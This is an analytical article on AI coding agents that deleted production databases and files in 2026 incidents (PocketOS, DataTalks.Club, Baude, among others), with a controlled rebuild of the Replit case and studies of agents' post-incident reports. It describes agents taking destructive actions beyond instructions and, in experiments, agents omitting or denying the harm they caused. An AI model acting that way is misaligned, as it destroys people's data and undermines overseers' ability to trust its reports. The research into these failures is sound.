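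Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database behind its course platform, including two and a half years of students' work. His alexeyondata post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes the sequence in unusual detail.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no existing resources and began building a second set. He stopped it and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

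While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over his old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's list of resources now described the live platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the resources and that removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev agreed and let it run.

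The agent's argument had been sound until the state file changed. That argument did more damage than anything the agent wrote afterward, because Grigorev acted on it. Earlier, the agent had rightly advised him to keep the new project separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. If the old state file had still been missing, `terraform destroy` could have removed only the duplicates. It deleted the production database because the old state file was back in place.

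When the platform went down, Grigorev asked the agent where the database was, and it correctly answered that the database was gone. He quotes the reply as "Oh, sorry, your database is gone" in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, but his post mentions no apology. He also gives two versions of the agent's argument for `terraform destroy`, so he is probably paraphrasing. The agent does not explain the cause or judge the chance of recovery in either account, and Grigorev worked out the cause himself.

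He wasn't worried at first, because Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, made a snapshot every night at 2 AM. But the AWS console showed no snapshots. Although the event log recorded that night's backup, clicking on the entry opened nothing. He learned that deleting a managed database also deletes its automated snapshots.

Around midnight he opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a plan with faster responses, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in 40 minutes. Its staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all the snapshots, but they also found a snapshot on their side that Grigorev couldn't see. Exactly 24 hours after the deletion, AWS made it visible in his account. The restored course-answers table held 1,943,200 rows.

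Lemkin's agent was wrong about recovery because it had no information. In this case, even an agent that had carefully checked the console would have found no snapshot and might have reported that none existed; only the host's staff could establish that one did.

Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform and runs its commands himself. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup into a fresh database and queries it, a read-after-write check for backups. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude, because he saw the command and didn't stop it.

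### PocketOS, April 2026: the confession and the cause

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway. The volume it deleted was the production one, and the deletion took a single request and nine seconds.

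In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane prints the agent's answer when he asked why it had done this. The agent began by quoting an instruction never to guess, then wrote, "and that's exactly what I did". It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

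The agent described its action correctly, since Railway confirmed the request and published the same command. Its explanation of the cause is plausible but hard to check. A log could show whether the agent had opened the documentation, but Crane published no log. The agent's claim that it guessed could be confirmed only if it had written down the assumption before acting.

Crane presents the confession as the agent listing, "on the record, in writing", the safety rules it had broken. The list supports this less well than Crane suggests, because the only system rule the agent quotes in full forbids destructive Git commands and, as quoted, doesn't mention volumes. The agent sensibly extended this rule to databases by arguing that deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push", a command that overwrites Git history. Some of the other "principles" read more like general good practice than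 instructions.

The published confession also leaves out two conditions that made the agent's bad guess so damaging. The first was the access token, which works like a password. The agent had found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own report on the incident, Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered everything in the customer's account.

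The two sides disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and environment, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to get. So Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment, but he seems to have been right that an ordinary token couldn't be limited to managing web addresses, since Abdelwahab lists none of that kind.

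The second condition was that deleting the volume also deleted the customer's backups. Railway's documentation stated this at the time, but Crane learned of it only after the deletion. Railway's website delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but a deletion request sent directly to Railway's programming interface took effect immediately.

The same guess would have produced an error message if the token had covered only staging, and Crane could have undone the deletion if the 48-hour delay had applied. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company had extended the delay to requests from programs. Like Replit, Railway limited the damage an agent's mistake could do without needing to know why the agent made it. But Railway still warns in its backup guide that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so it recommends separate database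 dumps.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Cursor had responded to an earlier case that Crane cites, from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

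### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Crane wrote in his post that three months of reservations and new customers were gone. That accurately described his situation at the time, more than 30 hours after the deletion. His newest usable backup was three months old, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything more recent, and he had spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

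On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data" and explained that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as data center failures. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the website. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* attributes the recovery to the provider's backups, which fits Abdelwahab's explanation.

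The data therefore came back, and the accounts conflict mainly because they date from different days. No independent party has published a comparison of the records before and after. Crane's customers had been working on the three-month-old copy for days, so somebody presumably had to merge their new entries with the recovered ones.

Some readers will still have believed the earlier account. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported on 29 April that PocketOS had recovered its data, but a few paragraphs later quoted Crane's statement that the reservations "are gone" without noting that it was out of date.

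The agent had called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". This was a fair general description of Railway's programming interface at the time, but wrong as a prediction about Crane's data. There is no sign that Crane relied on it, and he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The loss looked final because Railway failed to answer and its documentation supported the agent's mistaken conclusion, unlike in Lemkin's case, where reading the manual would have corrected the agent.

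The confession affected the coverage more than the recovery. Crane put "It Confessed in Writing" near the top of his post. Mallett's headline added that the agent "Then Apologized", although the text Crane published contains no apology. Other outlets were more careful than most had been in July 2025. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* left the confession out of its headline and began with the agent's production-level access. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take the details with "a grain of salt", because some came from the chatbot.

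### An unprompted disclosure, July 2026

One agent reported its mistake without being asked. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which was working directly on the production database of a personal website. Within minutes of the damage, the agent interrupted its routine progress reports to write that it had to stop and check for harm. It then wrote that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame and that it had to tell the developer immediately.

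The explanation of the cause is also unusually well supported. The agent had used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from a folder of recorded changes. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two of them, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared entirely. The folder was out of date and didn't include those two tables, so a rebuild from it would have left them out.

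An honest report within minutes was useful, but the developer could recover only part of the data from backups and other sources. The developer had to rebuild the rest, which no backup held.

### 48,000 files and a professor's notes, September and November 2026

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the work went well, but the agent deleted about 48,000 live files while rebuilding a test environment. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only a copy and that the deletion took 103 seconds. Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the story.

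A Windows junction looks like a folder but leads to a folder somewhere else. Suppose a test folder called `copy` contains a junction named `data` that points to the live data. A program that deletes everything inside `copy` and treats `data` as an ordinary folder will follow the junction and delete the live files. The agent could have restricted every command to the copy, as instructed, and still have destroyed the originals. To avoid this, it would have had to check for junctions first.

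Fadilpašić (2026) took the headline of *I broke something* from the agent's message and reported that the agent apologized. The quote is true, but the developer can't learn from it which files are missing or why. SC Media UK's headline is more useful because it names the junctions.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository beyond repair. Git normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the project's files can delete the history too. Reddit users criticized the developer for having no remote copy, which Gupta had recommended after his own incident with Gemini CLI.

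On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes were gone. He restored them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* quotes the agent's reply in its headline: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The first sentence suggests that Baude had already complained, so the reply doesn't show whether the agent would have reported the loss unprompted. The second is correct about the deletion, but "carelessness" is no better supported than "panicked". Cross notes that the cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools or overly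 broad permissions, and Baude hasn't disclosed which Claude model or interface he used. Neither Cross nor SC Media UK reports a response from Anthropic.

### Whether disclosure improved after July 2025

The table covers the five later cases in which some of the agent's own words, or a paraphrase of them, are public.

| Case | Did the user ask first? | The deletion | The cause | Recovery | What happened to the data |
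|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | Right | No claim published | No claim published | Back after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Yes, about the reason | Right | Plausible but incomplete | Called the action irreversible | Back after about three days |
| Personal website | No | Right | Accepted blame; the mechanism has good support | No claim published | Partly recovered |
| 48,000 files | Unclear | Right but vague | No claim published | No claim published | Git history lost |
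| Baude | Apparently | Right | "Carelessness", unsupported | No claim published | Back from Dropbox |

These agents look more accurate than those of July 2025, mainly about recovery. Both July agents falsely told their users that the data was beyond saving. None of the five later agents is known to have done so, if the PocketOS agent's "irreversible" counts as a general remark. Their accounts of causes show less sign of progress, since they still explained their actions in terms of human failings or broken rules.

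The evidence that agents disclosed deletions sooner is weaker and rests on the personal website. Grigorev noticed that his platform was down before he asked about the database, and Baude seems to have found the loss himself. Crane's post doesn't make clear whether the agent reported the deletion before he questioned it.

The seven cases are weaker evidence of a change in recovery claims than a simple calculation suggests. If two false claims had fallen at random among the seven, the chance of both landing on the two July cases would be 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, which many researchers would call statistically significant. But Lemkin's and Gupta's cases became well known partly because of the false claims, so they are not a fair sample of what agents wrote in 2025. The later messages survive mostly as excerpts and headlines, which could easily omit a wrong statement about backups. Even if the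 five later cases were a random sample with complete transcripts, finding no false claims among them would be compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, by the usual 95% standard.

The users had also changed their behavior. Grigorev went to the AWS console and then to its support staff, Crane went to Railway, and Baude went to Dropbox. Because they didn't ask the agents about recovery, the agents had fewer chances to be wrong about it. All five of the later agents also used Claude models, whereas Gupta's used Gemini, so a difference between products could look like progress over time.

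Publicity skews the sample in both directions. A user who loses a folder, gets an accurate warning and quickly restores it has little reason to post about it. A deletion that the agent never mentions may go unnoticed for months. Some agents also stop before writing any report, which happened often in the experiments in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

Other losses appear only in support forums. In a 2026 post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo told Railway that its built-in agent, asked to analyze a connection error, had instead replaced the database and deleted the disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups. In its account of the PocketOS incident, Railway recommends this agent as safer because the agent submits destructive changes for the user's review. johanstivenrengifo doesn't say whether they saw or approved such a change.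 The thread has no replies, and the user marked it as solved without saying whether the data was recovered.

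## Rebuilding the Replit incident without the agent's word, 2026

No log of Lemkin's session is public, so outsiders can't look up what emptied the database. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested the published explanation by rebuilding the situation offline and running 2026 models in it repeatedly. Ordinary code checked whether the data survived, so the result doesn't depend on any agent's description of what it did.

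### From a report to an experiment

The ROGUE-AI system breaks an incident report into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. In the Replit version, the task is to repair a broken search for executives in a demo application. The environment is a repository under a code freeze, and the hazard is a test suite that uses the production database. The action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of the production rows.

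The rebuild has two versions. In the first, previews, tests and the live site share one database, as noted in the project's README, and the tests begin by recreating the table of executives. An agent that repairs the search and runs `make test` to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 records. In the second version, the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. The freeze, the task and the reason to run the tests are the same in both versions.

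The control is necessary because an agent might wipe the table for some other reason, for instance while repairing the search, and the shared database would then not be to blame. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of the hazard on a given model as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

They estimate each probability by the share of sessions that ended in harm. The models wiped the rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 without it, so the estimated effect is about 50 percentage points. With only 15 control sessions, the true control rate could be as high as about 20% at 95% confidence, which would still leave an effect of about 30 points.

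AI agents did most of the building, so Wang and colleagues added checks on the agents' work. A script written to act recklessly had to cause the harm in the first copy but not in the control. A model from a different vendor reviewed whether a normal way of doing the task would lead to the hazard. A build also failed if it added a rule or pressure that the report didn't mention. The last check matters in the Replit case because an invented deadline could itself have produced a rash command.

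### Large differences between models

The figure of about half averages five models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna wiped no rows in 6 sessions, and none in 60 more when Wang and colleagues repeated the test. Its estimated effect is zero, and its true harm rate is probably below 5.5%. In the sessions broken down by model, GPT-5.6-sol wiped the rows in 0 of 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 3. The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, must have wiped them most of the time for the average to reach one half.

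This is unusual for the study. Across all 108 replications, differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between replications explained 75%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the rebuild in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both ran unattended with approval prompts off. Neither deleted the rows in three runs, and both models asked for permission because of the freeze.

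That is encouraging but weak evidence. An agent that wiped the database a third of the time would still get through three runs without harm about 30% of the time, or (2/3)³. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore be no safer in Claude Code than in the researchers' own harness. Asking for permission also doesn't show that the agent noticed the shared database, and a user who answered "go ahead" might still have lost the rows. In another replication, the agent had to copy files that were only empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud, then delete the originals. Both products destroyed the files in all three runs.

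### What the rebuild assumes

The command in the rebuild differs from the one the agent described. Lemkin's agent confessed to running a schema push, `npm run db:push`, and no public account of the incident mentions a test run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the mechanism when a report doesn't give one. There is much better evidence that development and production shared a database, since Masad said that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

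The rebuild also starts with a full database, whereas the agent said in its confession that it ran the push after the database appeared empty. The rebuild therefore doesn't test whether an agent that sees empty results will run a destructive command, and it can't show whether the original data was already gone before the push. The figure of 1,206 records also comes from the confession, but the number of rows hardly affects the result.

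In a second check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident recurred, which may be little better than chance. A builder who made different choices from the same Replit reports could have produced a version that no model failed.

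The Replit result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a routine step can destroy live data when development work and live customers share a database, and that giving each its own database, as Replit later did, prevents this.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, but that figure includes successes with older or weaker models and with builds revised after they had failed. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%.

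### What this implies about the "panic"

In the rebuild, the database contains data and the user only wants a search repaired, so nothing resembles an emergency. Some models destroy the data anyway, which means the original deletion can be explained without panic. The agent's statement that it panicked could still be true, because the same harm can have more than one cause.

Wang and colleagues looked for causes without asking the agents for their reasons. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 replications it had repeated most often, changed one element at a time and reran the sessions. Before any change, the models caused harm in 85 to 98% of these sessions. The table shows the results of adding text.

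| Added text | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| The rule, repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note warned that the tests drop the production database. Repeating the rule helped much less, which may help explain why Lemkin's eleven warnings about the freeze failed. An agent told not to change anything may still not know that a particular command makes changes.

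The researchers also cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times without changes and five times with each of several edits. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning about the hazard had the same effect, whether it came early or late. Only 14 were rare slips, in which the model seldom repeated its choice. Most of these failures therefore don't fit the description of a momentary loss of composure, which should look like a rare slip.

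However, some models were sensitive to pressure in the wording of the task, which an investigator can find and remove. Removing it cut harm to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. This sensitivity may be the closest measurable equivalent of "panic", but it isn't evidence of an emotion in the model. The tests also pooled many incidents, so they don't identify the cause of the Replit deletion.

The replications also don't show how the model behind Replit's agent would have behaved in July 2025. Wang and colleagues ran later models in a simple harness, without the nine days of conversation that preceded Lemkin's loss. Neither GPT-5.6-luna's clean record nor the failures of other models can establish whether the original model would have run the tests. Some models may also have known the story from their training data. However, when given the opening of each replication, three models correctly named the incident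 in only 12 of 108 cases, and the incident recurred about as often in those 12 cases as in the rest.

### What agents reported after causing harm

Code had already determined what happened in each session, so Wang and colleagues could compare the agents' final messages with the facts. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, or 57%. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49, or 37%.

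The published totals combine two different faults. An agent that wipes a live database through a test command may never learn that it did so, and its report that it repaired the search would count as an omission. It is worse for an agent to read an error about missing customers and then write that all is well.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes a similar comparison for smaller models, most with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the state of a synthetic shop's database before and after each trial and never used the agent's account as evidence of damage. Of the 739 trials with damage, 123 ended without a report, nearly all because the agent had used up its 15 turns. At least 26 of the 616 written reports (4%) missed or denied the change.

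The much lower rate has at least two likely explanations. Many of the tasks asked for a deletion or clean-up, so the agent knew it had removed something. The scoring was also lenient. A report normally passed if it contained the name of the changed object, and the researchers reread only the reports that failed, so the true rate could be higher.

Both studies measured whether agents admitted damage, which the Replit agent eventually did at great length, but neither reports how often an agent wrongly called the damage permanent. The database study shows why it is hard for an agent to judge whether damage is permanent. With default settings, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials on the database system Cassandra, and its automatic snapshots restored all of them. On MySQL they did so in 66 of 432 trials, and all of those losses were permanent. However, the researchers had cleared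 MySQL's change log, which might have allowed some recovery on a real server.

### How accurate the public reports were

Wang and colleagues also compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source their checking agents could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a victim's account. They confirmed 168 records as written and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Another 2 conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

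One of the contradicted stories was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Three in ten records therefore needed a correction, but outright false stories seem to be rare. "Confirmed" means only that a record matched its best source, which may itself be mistaken. For example, a record of Gupta's theory that the files had been overwritten would have matched the detailed explanation on his blog, but the files were in `C:\` all along.

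### The records an insurer would want

An insurer deciding whether to pay for a deleted database needs evidence about the actual loss and can't rely on rerunning the incident with a different model. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* scores such cases from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: whether technical limits constrained the agent, whether surviving records are enough to reconstruct what happened, and whether insurance covers the result.

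The Replit case gets 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance. The control score is 0 because the agent could reach production data despite the freeze instructions. A 0 for control is enough to place the case in the "Unbounded" category. The insurance score is 1 because existing policies might cover the loss, but no public claim has tested this.

The paper's score of 2 for evidence looks generous. A score of 2 requires logs that have been kept and matched across the main systems, and the paper infers from public accounts that such logs exist. It gives the Air Canada chatbot case only a 1, partly because the public decision doesn't show that the airline produced its records. Replit hasn't published its records either, and the paper's rule is to choose the lower score when in doubt.

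The difference between a 1 and a 2 for evidence doesn't matter while control is 0. If separate databases had earned Replit a 2 for control, a 2 for evidence would make the case "Controlled and retained", meaning that the customer knowingly carries the risk, while a 1 would make it "Unreconstructable".

In place of the agent's narrative, the framework lists seven families of records. The table applies them to Lemkin's case.

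| Records | In Lemkin's case | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and policies | System prompt, `replit.md`, the freeze | A few quoted lines |
| Inputs and context | Lemkin's prompts and the text the model could still read | Selected screenshots |
| Model and vendor | Model name, version and settings | No company record |
| Tools and identities | Commands, credentials and their permissions | No log |
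| Human decisions | Approvals and warnings | Lemkin's account |
| Outputs, actions and business state | Agent's messages, database operations, rows before and after | Screenshots of messages |
| Loss and claim | Timeline, recovery steps, cost | Dated posts, no calculated loss |

Records of the commands and database operations would be the most useful. The context record would show whether the destructive command was still in the agent's context when it wrote that "something happened" to the data. A copy of the rows would show how many of the lost executive records described real people. An adjuster would also need to match these records by time, because a list of commands without the corresponding database changes can't show which command caused the damage.

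Replit would have held most of this material, but Lemkin had the loss to claim. The paper therefore advises customers to sign contracts that require vendors to keep such records and hand them over after an incident. It counts a missing clause as a weakness in control. This advice is practical for a large company, but a person on a $25 monthly plan is unlikely to negotiate such a clause.

None of the seven families would show whether the agent had panicked. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* suggests that ordinary logs wouldn't either. The paper examines one hand-made sample trace for each of six widely used ways of recording agents' work, and the model's reasoning was unavailable in all six. Real logs could contain more or less than these samples.

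The same paper scores the public record of the Replit case on seven properties. It rates the action and the operator's identity as fully recoverable, and the inputs and the resulting state as partly recoverable. The policy applied, the agent's authorization and its reasoning score zero. Counting partial items as half gives (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 7, or 42.9%. This may be too high, because the paper assumes that the action was a `DROP DATABASE` command. Rating the action as partly recoverable would lower the score to 35.7%.

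Both papers' measures of the evidence are preliminary. One researcher produced the 42.9% figure from a single reconstruction with four entries. The insurance framework relies on public reports, and nobody has tested it against a large set of real claims or checked whether different assessors would give the same scores.

### What the Agent Incident Registry records

*The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record had to have a source that the researchers could open and a supporting quotation. The researchers noted the kind of system, its autonomy, what triggered the event, any known safeguards and whether a real party suffered harm. They marked details as unknown when the source didn't give them.

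Replit's entry is AIR-2025-0061. The registry classifies the agent as "semi-autonomous" because it was working on a coding task that a user had given it, but issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. This classification fits the public evidence and doesn't depend on the agent's confession. Replit's case is one of 92 in the registry in which no attacker triggered the failure, 87 of which involved real harm.

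The registry is less suited to recording the effects of the agent's statements. It assigns each event only one causal role, such as "agent acted" or "human acted on output", but the deletion belongs under the first and Lemkin's belief that rollback was impossible belongs under the second. The researchers also found too little information in their sources to analyze whether harm was reversible. A user of the registry could therefore miss that the agent had wrongly described the loss as permanent.

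The registry can't show how often agents fail, because it counts public disclosures, not total agent use. For 390 of the 487 cases, its sources don't establish whether safeguards worked. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't measure independent agreement. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They point out that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. The Replit incident is known mainly through screenshots of the agent's messages, so quoting those messages doesn't establish that they were accurate.
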